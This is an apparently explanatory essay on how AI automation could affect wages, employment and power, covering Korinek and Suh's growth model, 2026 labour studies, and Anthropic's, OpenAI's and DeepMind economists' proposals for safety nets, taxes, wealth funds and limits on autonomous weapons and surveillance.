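Until machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, nearly all the gain from automation goes to workers, because machines are plentiful and human work is the bottleneck. A government looking at wages at that point would see the best labour market in history. Wages peak when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by 85 per cent while output keeps rising. At 91 per cent, so few purely human tasks remain that some people go back to work machines can also do, and a worker earns only what machinery doing the same work would earn.

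The turning point depends on the amount of capital. If firms build more machines, each human task becomes scarce again and wages recover. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation and simulate it in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain | Output grows about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it |
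| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated; growth reaches 18 per cent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years and growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, with a long tail that machines cannot do | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

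In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse once machines can do every task, however much people save or invest. With their settings, which put the share of tasks already automated at 61 per cent, wages end at little more than a third of their starting level. If some tasks always remain for people, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. With the same settings, wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse when the rate exceeds 18 per cent. At the 9 per cent rate, the model also implies wage growth of 18 per cent a year, which no country has come close to sustaining, so the thresholds illustrate the mechanism but are poor guides to policy.

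The bout of automation matters most for Anthropic's distinction between temporary and lasting shocks, because for nine years the people it harmed could not tell which kind they were in.

In the model, pay collapses but nobody loses a job, because wages adjust until everyone works. Wages would not adjust this way in a country with minimum wages, workers who have rent to pay, and employers who prefer layoffs to pay cuts. Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main warning sign, but it recognises that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security erode, and it wants governments to track wages and labour's share of national income too.

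The model also has no inequality, because a single household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. That household grows richer even as its wage falls. In reality, sharing the gains is a problem because many people own little besides their ability to work. Korinek and Suh's result therefore supports Anthropic's worry about sharing only when combined with the fact that capital is unequally owned, which the agendas address in their proposals for taxes and wealth funds.

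### How fast the economy could grow

The 18 per cent growth rate in Korinek and Suh's scenarios depends mainly on their assumption that each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Once machines can do everything, including making more machines, output grows as fast as owners reinvest. The 18 per cent is what remains after allowing for wear on the capital and for people's preference for spending now. If a dollar of capital produced 30 cents, the same equation would give 8 per cent. Nobody has measured this return in a fully automated economy because no such economy exists.

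Physical limits could reduce growth much further. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, land or energy, and give it a tenth of national income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, because the fixed resource limits investment and capital stops keeping pace with automation. Growth eventually stops as well.

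Scarce resources would weaken the claim that growth will be easy. They would take away the abundance Amodei expects and still leave workers with low wages, so a government might have to support many more people from an economy that was barely growing. Anthropic's framework considers a similar case, in which displacement coincides with inflation or a fiscal crisis, and says the response would then need to rely on measures that require no new spending.

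Automating research has the opposite effect. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines can produce new technology as well as goods, the returns to both capital and labour rise, and output can eventually accelerate until it becomes infinite in finite time. That result is a sign that the model leaves something out, but a weaker version of the effect is plausible. It relies on AI speeding up its own improvement, which METR has begun to measure inside Anthropic. However, METR measured progress on tests of AI, and nobody has yet shown a similar speed-up in factories, clinics or farms, where new ideas need trials and construction.

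### Whether new work would absorb people

The usual answer to fears about automation is that economies create new jobs. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a study from the French Treasury, observes that in earlier technological revolutions the jobs created by new technologies made up for those lost. One explanation economists offer is that cheaper production lowers prices, so people buy more, and an industry can employ as many workers as before even though each produces more. The strong version of this is the *Jevons paradox*, named after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal increased the demand for it. Another explanation is that technology creates occupations nobody had imagined. A third is *comparative advantage*, which means that even if machines are better at everything, people can specialise in the work where their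 disadvantage is smallest.

Amodei himself has used some of these arguments. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he cited the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If AI does 90 per cent of a lawyer's work, the lawyer can handle up to ten times as many cases, and the 10 per cent that still needs a person becomes the bottleneck. Korinek and Suh's model has the same bottleneck in the phase where wages rise with automation.

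His objection is about pace. People need time to train and move, and employers need time to think of new work for them. In his June essay he warns that AI may advance too fast for the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage to keep people employed. That would explain a painful decade, but anyone who predicts a lasting fall in the demand for labour also needs a reason why people would not eventually catch up.

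Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only look new because economists describe jobs at too high a level. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI models, did not exist before such models. But it consists of deciding what result one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If new occupations always recombine the same basic mental operations, a machine that could perform every operation could do any new job as soon as someone invented it.

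The argument holds if AI can perform every operation, including physical ones, more cheaply than a person. If AI falls short on even a few, people may still do any new job that requires one of them, and may be paid well because their work is the bottleneck. Judgement could be one such operation, since METR found it weak in 2026 models, although AI companies are working hard to improve it.

Comparative advantage ensures that people have some task worth doing, but the task may not pay a living wage. If a machine can do the same work for a dollar an hour, a person who specialises in it earns about a dollar an hour.

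People may also want some work to stay human even when machines can do it. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs would keep labour scarce and let wages grow despite AGI. Nobody knows how many customers would pay extra for a human teacher, nurse or waiter once the alternative is good and cheap.

Employers also have some choice over whether AI replaces workers. In a January essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei distinguishes between saving costs by doing the same work with fewer people and doing more with the same number. He wants AI companies to steer customers toward doing more, and he expects the market to produce both eventually. His own company sells to both kinds of customer, so its advice may influence them less than their budgets do.

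### What the labour data of 2026 show

The largest American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses pay records from ADP, a payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, splits them into five groups, and compares workers of different ages.

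They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

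Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and held steady or grew where people used it mostly to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than the unwritten knowledge that comes with experience, which would explain why beginners are hurt first.

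The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker. In firms with data back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9 points when comparing occupations with similar proportions of graduates, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, after adding controls for interest rates and remote work. Education may be a rival explanation, or AI may be affecting graduates' jobs because it is good at what colleges teach. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

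Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to critics that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that controlling for interest rates alone hardly changes it. They still describe their findings as correlations.

Canadian data show a different pattern. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Statistics Canada economists examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Between the six months before ChatGPT and the six months before August 2026, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause of the decline, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

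Hiring in occupations that involve much coding fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. American tariffs and abrupt changes in immigration also made the effect of AI harder to isolate. Mehdi and Frenette's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. However, the Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports hints that some people are finding it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

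The Canadian age group is wider than the American one, so a fall confined to people in their first job might not show up in it. Surveys also cover fewer people than payroll records, which makes small groups hard to measure. The Canadian results are evidence against a large effect so far, but they could have missed a modest one among recent graduates.

Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at the Banque de France, surveyed some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees between February and April 2026. Two thirds used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years the firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. However, an earlier Banque de France (2026) note on the euro area reported that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Growing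 firms may adopt AI sooner, in which case their growth would explain both their AI use and their optimism about employment.

The French firms did not expect to cut their prices much. The Jevons paradox depends on lower prices, or better products at the same price, to bring in the extra customers who keep workers busy. If firms keep the savings as profit, output per worker rises but sales may not. The firms' three-year expectations are guesses, though, and managers who had used AI for only a year or two had little experience to base them on.

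The healthy totals in all these studies are not strong evidence against the substitution premise. Wages also rise at first in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, so an economy heading for collapse could look much like one that will adapt. The fall in hiring of young Americans is not strong evidence for the premise either, because employers who are unsure what AI will do next year have reason to postpone hiring and may resume when they know.

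In the ADP data, employment in less exposed occupations grew by 5 to 16 per cent depending on the age group, and it grew no faster for young workers than for older ones. If large numbers of would-be programmers had moved into nursing or construction, young people's employment in such jobs should have grown unusually fast. Many may have stayed in education, or taken jobs in new and small firms, which are scarce in the ADP sample.

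A better test will come as these people age. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the most exposed occupations already trail the least exposed by 5 to 7 points, depending on the sample of firms, and the lower figure could be due to chance. If people not hired at 23 find ordinary work by 30, AI will have delayed their careers. If the gap persists as they age and is wider for the workers who come after them, the case for a lasting fall in demand will be much stronger, but governments will not know until about 2030.

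## Proposals for jobs, taxes and shared wealth

A government that waits for proof of a lasting fall in the demand for labour may not get that proof until about 2030, and will then have to rely on whatever systems it has to help people. The economic agendas of 2026 are attempts to prepare sooner. Anthropic ties its measures to unemployment levels, and OpenAI proposes a range of options centred on shared ownership. Two economists at Google DeepMind looked for policies worth starting under almost any forecast.

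### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic wants the American government to measure AI's effects sooner and pay benefits faster, whatever happens to unemployment. It asks for better-funded statistical agencies, and for rules that make AI companies and the firms using their products report how they use AI and what happens to their workforces. A small government unit would track AI's spread through the economy and warn officials when to act. Anthropic also wants new computer systems for unemployment insurance, because many states' old ones were overwhelmed during the pandemic, took months to add emergency payments and paid out billions of dollars improperly. These measures would also help in an ordinary recession, so the case for them depends very little on any forecast about AI.

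The rest of the framework has three tiers.

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 per cent, with workers changing jobs often | Investment accounts for all; wage insurance; tax credits for retaining workers; training grants; easier entry to licensed occupations; better job matching |
| About 10 per cent | Longer unemployment insurance; extra help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments for basic needs; measures to slow displacement |
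| Above historical peaks | Lasting income replacement; new taxes; possibly a basic income or public wealth funds; more publicly funded work in fields such as teaching and care |

The investment accounts come first because they need time to grow. The federal government already opens accounts for newborns, but these can hold only index funds. Anthropic would extend the accounts to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. It would also let them hold shares in AI companies. The company concedes that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon. An account that starts with $1,000 and grows 7 per cent a year holds about $1,400 after five years, or about two and a half weeks of a $30,000 income.

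*Wage insurance* temporarily replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If it covered half the loss, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year. American evidence suggests that it pays for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less in unemployment benefits and pay more income tax. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

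Anthropic's second tier of proposals would extend unemployment benefits automatically, in every state at once. The existing extension programme, created in 1970, can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. However, many people laid off in the pandemic later returned to their old employers, which workers whose occupations have disappeared cannot do. New entrants to the labour market who cannot find a job after a documented search would also qualify for basic-needs payments, which matters because the clearest losses so far are among people who were never hired.

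Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives that slow displacement at this level. These measures would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

The third tier is the least developed. Benefits would gradually move from a share of each person's former pay towards a common minimum, because paying people according to what they earned years ago becomes hard to defend. Anthropic names possible taxes and ways of distributing the money but does not yet advocate any of them. It also doesn't give the unemployment rate at which the tier would begin, which a law would have to specify. American unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent for a month in 2020 and about 25 per cent in 1933, a difference of some 17 million people in today's labour force.

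The third tier also includes larger and longer wage insurance. Only people with jobs can receive it, so it fits badly with Anthropic's own warning about tying income to employment when the demand for work falls permanently.

The company pledged $350 million alongside Amodei's June essay, with $200 million for trials and evaluations of economic policies and $150 million for fellowships that help people early in their careers spread the benefits of AI across the United States. The trials may be more valuable than the fellowships, since little of the evidence on wage insurance or retraining comes from workers whose whole occupation was shrinking.

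### OpenAI's wealth fund and shorter week

The main proposal in OpenAI's April paper is a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would not depend on unemployment reaching a particular level. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and national managers would invest the fund in AI firms and other businesses. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), the company also wants safety-net programmes that can respond quickly.

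OpenAI's tax proposals are more specific than Anthropic's. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that OpenAI wants large economies to rely less on income and payroll taxes and more on taxes on company profits and capital gains. It also reports that OpenAI wants measures aimed at lasting profits from AI. The Decoder adds that the higher capital gains taxes would fall on top earners.

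OpenAI also proposes pilots of a four-day week with no loss of pay. Cutting 40 hours to 32 at the same salary raises hourly pay by 25 per cent, so an employer breaks even only if AI saves a fifth of working time. The experiments behind Acemoglu's forecast found that AI saved about 27 per cent of the time spent on the tasks where it helped. At that rate, a worker would have to spend roughly three quarters of the week on such tasks to free a day. Some programmers may do so, but few nurses or electricians do, which is a reason to run pilots in several occupations before passing a general law.

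Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* advised readers to keep OpenAI's self-interest in mind but called the paper's ideas more visionary and comprehensive than anything from public institutions. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, objected that the paper focuses too much on possibility and presents OpenAI as a responsible steward. Critics quoted by Fortune had already suspected that it was a cover for avoiding regulation. These objections are more about OpenAI than about the measures, and a legislature could adopt a wealth fund without trusting the company that proposed it.

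OpenAI received more than 400 responses by June. It is offering research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for work on these and related ideas.

### How DeepMind's economists compared policies

Jacobs and Imas judged their eleven policies by four criteria: whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, whether it protects their welfare, whether governments could carry it out, and whether it would work in different economic scenarios. For the longer paper, they had multiple AI agents assess each measure across the range of possible disruption.

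An automated method can apply the same questions to every policy and scenario, which would exhaust a human panel. But AI agents learn from much the same published research, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with independent experience. The ranking also depends on how much each criterion counts. A training grant might do well on feasibility and badly on durability, and a basic income the reverse, and deciding which criterion matters more is a political judgement. The scores are best read as an organised opinion about what existing research implies. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its essays as the authors' ideas and not as Google's official view.

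Jacobs and Imas combine their negative income tax with industrial policy aimed at particular sectors. They argue that the plan gives society a foundation that can adapt as disruption grows. With a guarantee of $30,000 for a person with no earnings, and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, the tax would work like this:

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
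| $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The payment depends on income, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused the loss or whether unemployment is high enough to trigger it. A worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 receives $10,000 even if they keep their job, and the payment stops if their pay recovers. This makes the policy useful in both temporary and lasting shocks.

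At least half of American workers earn less than $60,000, so a guarantee this generous would be expensive even in good times, paying a great many people before AI had displaced anyone. Reducing payments faster as earnings rise would save money, but people would keep less of each extra dollar they earned. To limit the early expense, a government could begin with a small guarantee, learn to run the system, and raise the guarantee if wages fell.

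### Insurance, dividends and capital

Eight months before its framework, Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a longer list of proposals from outside economists that the company did not necessarily endorse. One is "AI insurance", from Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania. It would follow Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that retrains and supports workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest starting such a scheme at about $700 million a year and adjusting its size as displacement changes. That sum would pay $30,000 a year to about 23,000 people, so the scheme's usefulness would depend mostly on how fast it could expand.

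Aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI depends on proving what caused the loss. A translator whose employer replaces her with software has an easy case, but one whose agency loses its customers to a cheaper rival using the same software may not. A stricter test wrongly excludes more people.

Marinescu's other proposal, the *digital dividend*, does not use that test. It would tax the digital sector to fund payments to the public, which could grow as the sector did. People would receive the payments whether or not AI had harmed them, so part of the money would go to those who were already doing well. Anthropic cites her essay *Resilient by Design* (2025) as the source of the proposal. The essay appears in the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford series on technology and government.

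*Universal basic capital* gives people assets instead of regular payments. Anthropic's accounts are an individual version, and OpenAI's fund is a collective one. An account holder can use the money to retrain or move house, but may have nothing left if they lose another job. A collective fund can keep its assets and distribute only the income, but the public must trust the managers and future governments not to spend the capital. Both give people a share in profits even if labour's share of national income falls, and both need either early investment or a very large transfer later.

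### What replacing incomes would cost

The United States has about 170 million people in its labour force and an economy of roughly $32 trillion a year. Paying $30,000 a year to a tenth of the labour force, or 17 million people, would cost $510 billion, which is 1.6 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Paying 30 per cent of the labour force would cost $1.53 trillion, or 4.8 per cent of GDP, a little less than the country spends on Social Security. These are gross figures, so they include people who would be unemployed in an ordinary year.

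The next table shows the same calculation after ten years of growth, assuming the labour force and the real value of the payment stay the same. The two fast growth rates are the low and high ends of Amodei's range.

| | Today | After 10 years at 2% | After 10 years at 10% | After 10 years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | $32 trillion | $39 trillion | $83 trillion | $198 trillion |
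| Cost for 10% of workers | 1.6% of GDP | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Cost for 30% of workers | 4.8% of GDP | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

Fast growth makes the payments look cheap mostly because they stay at $30,000 while the rest of the economy grows. That is about a third of output per person today, and would be about an eighth after a decade of 10 per cent growth. If voters insisted that the payments keep up with the economy, they would still cost 1.6 or 4.8 per cent of GDP, however fast it grew.

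The government would also lose tax revenue. If each displaced worker had earned $60,000 and paid a quarter of it in taxes, the loss would be $15,000 per worker. The total burden would then rise to 2.4 per cent of GDP if 10 per cent of workers were displaced, and to 7.2 per cent if 30 per cent were.

Anthropic's concern about tax bases is broader. Governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so revenue shrinks as a share of the economy when income moves from workers to owners. Suppose labour earns 60 per cent of national income and pays 30 per cent in tax, while capital earns the rest and pays 15 per cent. The government collects 24 per cent of national income. If labour's share halves, revenue falls to 19.5 per cent. The lost 4.5 points would nearly cover the cost of supporting 30 per cent of the workforce.

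In an economy 2.6 times as large, however, 19.5 per cent would still bring in about twice as much money as before. The government could afford the payments without any new tax if its other spending grew more slowly than the economy. New taxes would be most necessary if AI replaced workers and growth was disappointing, as in Korinek and Suh's model with scarce resources. Anthropic proposes new taxes only for an economy with record output, where raising money would be less urgent, though limiting inequality might be more so.

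Universal payments cost far more than targeted ones. Giving $30,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would take a quarter of today's GDP, or about a tenth after a decade of 10 per cent growth. Higher taxes on people who were still earning would recover some of that. A wealth fund that distributed 4 per cent of its value each year would need nearly $13 trillion, about 40 per cent of GDP, to pay the same amount to 17 million people. A fund that began with modest contributions would therefore not replace many incomes within ten years unless its investments grew extraordinarily fast.

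### When the trigger should start

In nearly every one of RAND's crisis games, players warned that workers could be displaced faster than unemployment systems and retraining could respond. A trigger lets legislators agree on emergency spending in advance, with no money spent unless a chosen measure crosses a set threshold, but choosing that measure is difficult.

The unemployment rate is familiar, and agencies report it every month, but it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and another 10 lose their jobs. If all 15 keep looking, the rate is 15 per cent. If six of them stop looking, it is 9 out of 94, or 9.6 per cent, which is just below Anthropic's second tier, although the same number of people have lost their incomes.

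Wages may also fall before employment does. Imas, introducing later research from Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages first. Trammell and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, note that owners of capital could take a much larger share of income even if many well-paid jobs survived. Neither shift would change the unemployment rate. Anthropic wants governments to watch such signals too, but does not make any of them a trigger.

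Concentrated job losses can also be severe without raising the national unemployment rate much. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, a May 2026 editorial, notes that competition from China eliminated perhaps 2 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, with large political consequences. Even if all those jobs had disappeared at once, the unemployment rate would have risen by little more than one percentage point. Americans aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the labour force, so if a fifth of them lost their jobs, the rate would rise by less than two points.

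*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes a broader index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity. The plan builds on a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The index would cover problems that the unemployment rate misses, including underemployment and lost wages. Tying the tax to the index would also help raise money when workers need it, since share prices may rise sharply because companies have replaced their staff.

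Broader indexes have problems too. Average wages jumped in the spring of 2020 because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average, so a trigger based on falling wages would not have activated. Using payroll records to follow the same people over time would avoid this error. Statistical agencies also revise their estimates of labour's share of income, so a government could start a tax based on one figure and learn a year later that it was wrong.

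Timing is a further difficulty. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* reports research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. Firms may adopt AI for several years without dismissing many people, then cut staff suddenly when sales fall. Policies triggered by unemployment would start in time, but officials would not know whether they faced a temporary recession or a lasting change. Korinek's advice applies in both cases. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek prefers government taxing and spending to monetary policy, calling the latter a blunt instrument for a shortfall in particular sectors because lower interest rates would also stimulate industries that were already booming.

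### Credits and taxes that firms can avoid

Tax credits for firms that retain workers can be a smaller saving over benefits than they appear, because the government cannot tell which workers a firm would have kept anyway. If a company with 1,000 employees plans to dismiss 50, a credit of $5,000 for each employee costs $5 million and saves at most 50 jobs, or at least $100,000 per job saved. Anthropic would limit the credits to workers who move into substantially different roles. This would exclude most workers the firm would have kept anyway, but it would also reward firms for changing job titles. Anthropic also warns that such credits can keep unproductive firms in business, and cites widespread fraud in a pandemic relief programme.

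American tax law also favours machines over training. In Anthropic's 2025 menu, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center observes that businesses can deduct the cost of AI systems at once but face restrictions on deducting training. She would let them deduct all job-related training immediately. A firm could still claim a conference in Hawaii as training, but it would gain only a tax deduction, not a payment for every employee.

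Taxes on AI itself may reach the profits more directly. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. AI companies often charge by the million tokens, which are the fragments of words that models read and write. Such a tax would raise little at first. The Hindustan Times editorial projected that Anthropic's annual revenue would reach $50 billion by the end of June. A 10 per cent levy on that would raise $5 billion, about 1 per cent of the cost of supporting 17 million people.

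It also matters where AI's owners are. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* distinguishes countries such as the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, from those that buy AI from abroad. Suppose a Canadian firm replaces a clerk paid $60,000 a year with an American AI system that costs $10,000 a year. Canada loses the tax on the clerk's wages but can tax the $50,000 the firm saves, if the firm keeps it as profit. If the American company has no serious rivals, it can raise its price towards $60,000, and almost all the gain leaves Canada. A Canadian tax on company profits would not capture this gain, because the Canadian firm deducts the payment as a business expense.

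*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also records an objection from the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. He argues that a tax on AI use would mostly make foreign models more attractive while creating the means to monitor what people do with AI. His point about foreign models is strongest against a tax on American AI companies. A tax based on the customer's location would add just as much to the price of a foreign model. Some use would still escape the tax, because a firm can download an open model and run it on its own computers without buying anything. Taxing chips and data centres would reach some of those firms, but not those that rent computers abroad.

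Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, also in Anthropic's menu, suggest that the right tax may change over time. While people remain the main consumers, a tax on the tokens they buy works much like a sales tax. If AI systems used most of the economy's resources, a tax on human customers would miss that activity, and governments might have to tax computing power, even though this would discourage investment. The menu placed such taxes in its moderate scenario, but Anthropic's 2026 framework mentions them only for the most extreme one.

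Ordinary taxes could do part of the job sooner. David Gamage, a tax law scholar, proposes dividing a multinational's profits among jurisdictions according to where its customers are, treating the parent and all its subsidiaries as one business. Moving a patent to a tax haven would then not lower its tax bill. He also suggests a low tax on business wealth to catch firms that understate their income. John Horton of MIT favours value-added tax, which every country in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development except the United States already has. Firms claim back the tax on what they buy, so each has a reason to record its suppliers' sales.

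A value-added tax reaches foreign AI through the prices customers pay, but it also falls on the people the money is meant to help. At a rate of 20 per cent, a $30,000 benefit buys goods worth $25,000 before tax. The government recovers the other $5,000, so it would have to set the benefit higher to make up for the tax. RAND recommends that countries coordinate AI taxes to prevent capital flight. Coordination takes years, but a country can tax its own customers without an international agreement.

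### Preparing without fixing the terms

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a Substack essay, argues that the AI companies' economic plans cannot work because the people affected have to win social contracts from the powerful, the public has not yet decided what it wants, and nobody knows what an economy with AGI will look like. This is a good reason not to set the level of an AI tax or a basic income today. It is a much weaker argument against repairing unemployment offices or collecting better wage data, which any later settlement would need.

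Hundreds of economists took the more urgent view in July 2026 and called for immediate action, as ABC News reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), written for a conference on the American budget, considers four scenarios and stresses the value of policies that work across them. Its approach is close to that of Jacobs and Imas, but comes from specialists in public finance.

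Economists and editorial writers disagree more about slowing AI down to protect jobs. The Hindustan Times editorial calls for governments to prepare a safety net but considers it unwise to inhibit the technology, given its likely benefits for wealth and medicine. Anthropic relies on a 2026 paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the opposite view, that a government should steer or delay a disruptive technology when it has only imperfect ways to compensate the losers. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how well the safety net works. The case for holding back AI to protect incomes would be weak if displaced workers received adequate payments within weeks, but considerably stronger if they waited months, as many did in 2020.

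## Who is assumed to gain power, and who is trusted with it

Every plan for supporting displaced workers assumes that the government wants to support them. Governments have practical reasons to keep workers content, because workers pay much of the tax, staff the army and the civil service, and can strike. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing a few AI companies and used machines for most of its work would need workers less.

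The agendas make three claims about who would gain power: the state over its citizens, a few companies over the state, and one country over the others. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Strict control of AI companies, for example, gives more power to the state.

### The state and its citizens

A government that wants to use force unlawfully needs many people to carry out its orders, and any of them may refuse. In his June essay, Amodei warns that AI could make those people unnecessary. Trained soldiers are more likely to object to an illegal order than a fully automated drone army, so a government with such an army could entrench itself without soldiers' consent. AI could also replace the officials who would otherwise read files on millions of citizens. It could infer the most private details of people's lives from widely available information,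 a possibility that current civil liberties law does not address. Amodei thinks AI is improving so fast that someone could seize power by surprise or in secret.

An order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people can refuse it. Suppose, for illustration, that an order needs 50 officers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is about 8 per cent. If the order needs only two drone operators, the chance that both obey is about 90 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since officers copy one another, and armies have carried out many unlawful orders. Human conscience is an unreliable safeguard, but it has the advantage that no government has to enact it.

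Surveillance changes in a similar way. If an analyst needed one hour to compile a file on each of 270 million American adults, the job would take 135,000 analysts a year, and some of them would probably tell a journalist about it. At ten cents a file, an AI model could do it for $27 million, with a handful of staff.

One of Amodei's four proposed remedies is to make fully autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that direct them, respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers as well as to their operators. A legal panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to recognize and respond to legitimate authority. People seizing power might disconnect the switch or retrain the system, so judges would need their own engineers to check that the safeguard still worked.

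He would also ban police and soldiers from using fully autonomous weapons inside the country, while allowing their use against foreign aggressors. Under the ban, police forces could not openly buy such weapons or train with them, which would make preparations for a coup harder to pass off as routine. A government willing to break the law could still use its drones at home.

To limit surveillance, he proposes closing the *data broker loophole*, which lets American agencies buy information that people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. The loophole predates modern AI, so Congress could close it without agreeing on any forecast about AI.

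The remaining proposal is a right to AI advice, which would give anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the AI that officials may use in that action. In a tax dispute, a shopkeeper would have as capable a model as the tax office, but the tax office could still have an advantage because it could run thousands of copies and has data the shopkeeper cannot see.

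### Companies and the state

Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely have sole control of AI. He compares AI companies to the East India Company and to the American industrial giants of the late nineteenth century, which grew powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. Besides regulation, he wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary businesses do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he wants the industry to try stronger arrangements. Unlike regulation, this remedy depends on the company's good faith, because the company decides how strong its overseer will be.

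OpenAI puts more weight on broad access. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argued that once developers know how to control superintelligence, they should make it cheap and widely available and avoid concentrating it in any person, company or country. Like Amodei's right to AI advice, broad access would help people in their dealings with one another and with officials. It would do less to limit the power of the company that supplies the AI, because the company can change or withdraw the model its customers use and may have a stronger one it has not released. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a few people inside one company briefly control the only superintelligent systems, and cheap access to an older model would not protect anyone from them.

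Critics objected in April that OpenAI's paper served the company's own interests, and the same objection applies to Anthropic's agenda. Broad access means more customers for OpenAI. Mandatory testing is easier for Anthropic, which already tests its models, than for a newcomer. Denying chips to China would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

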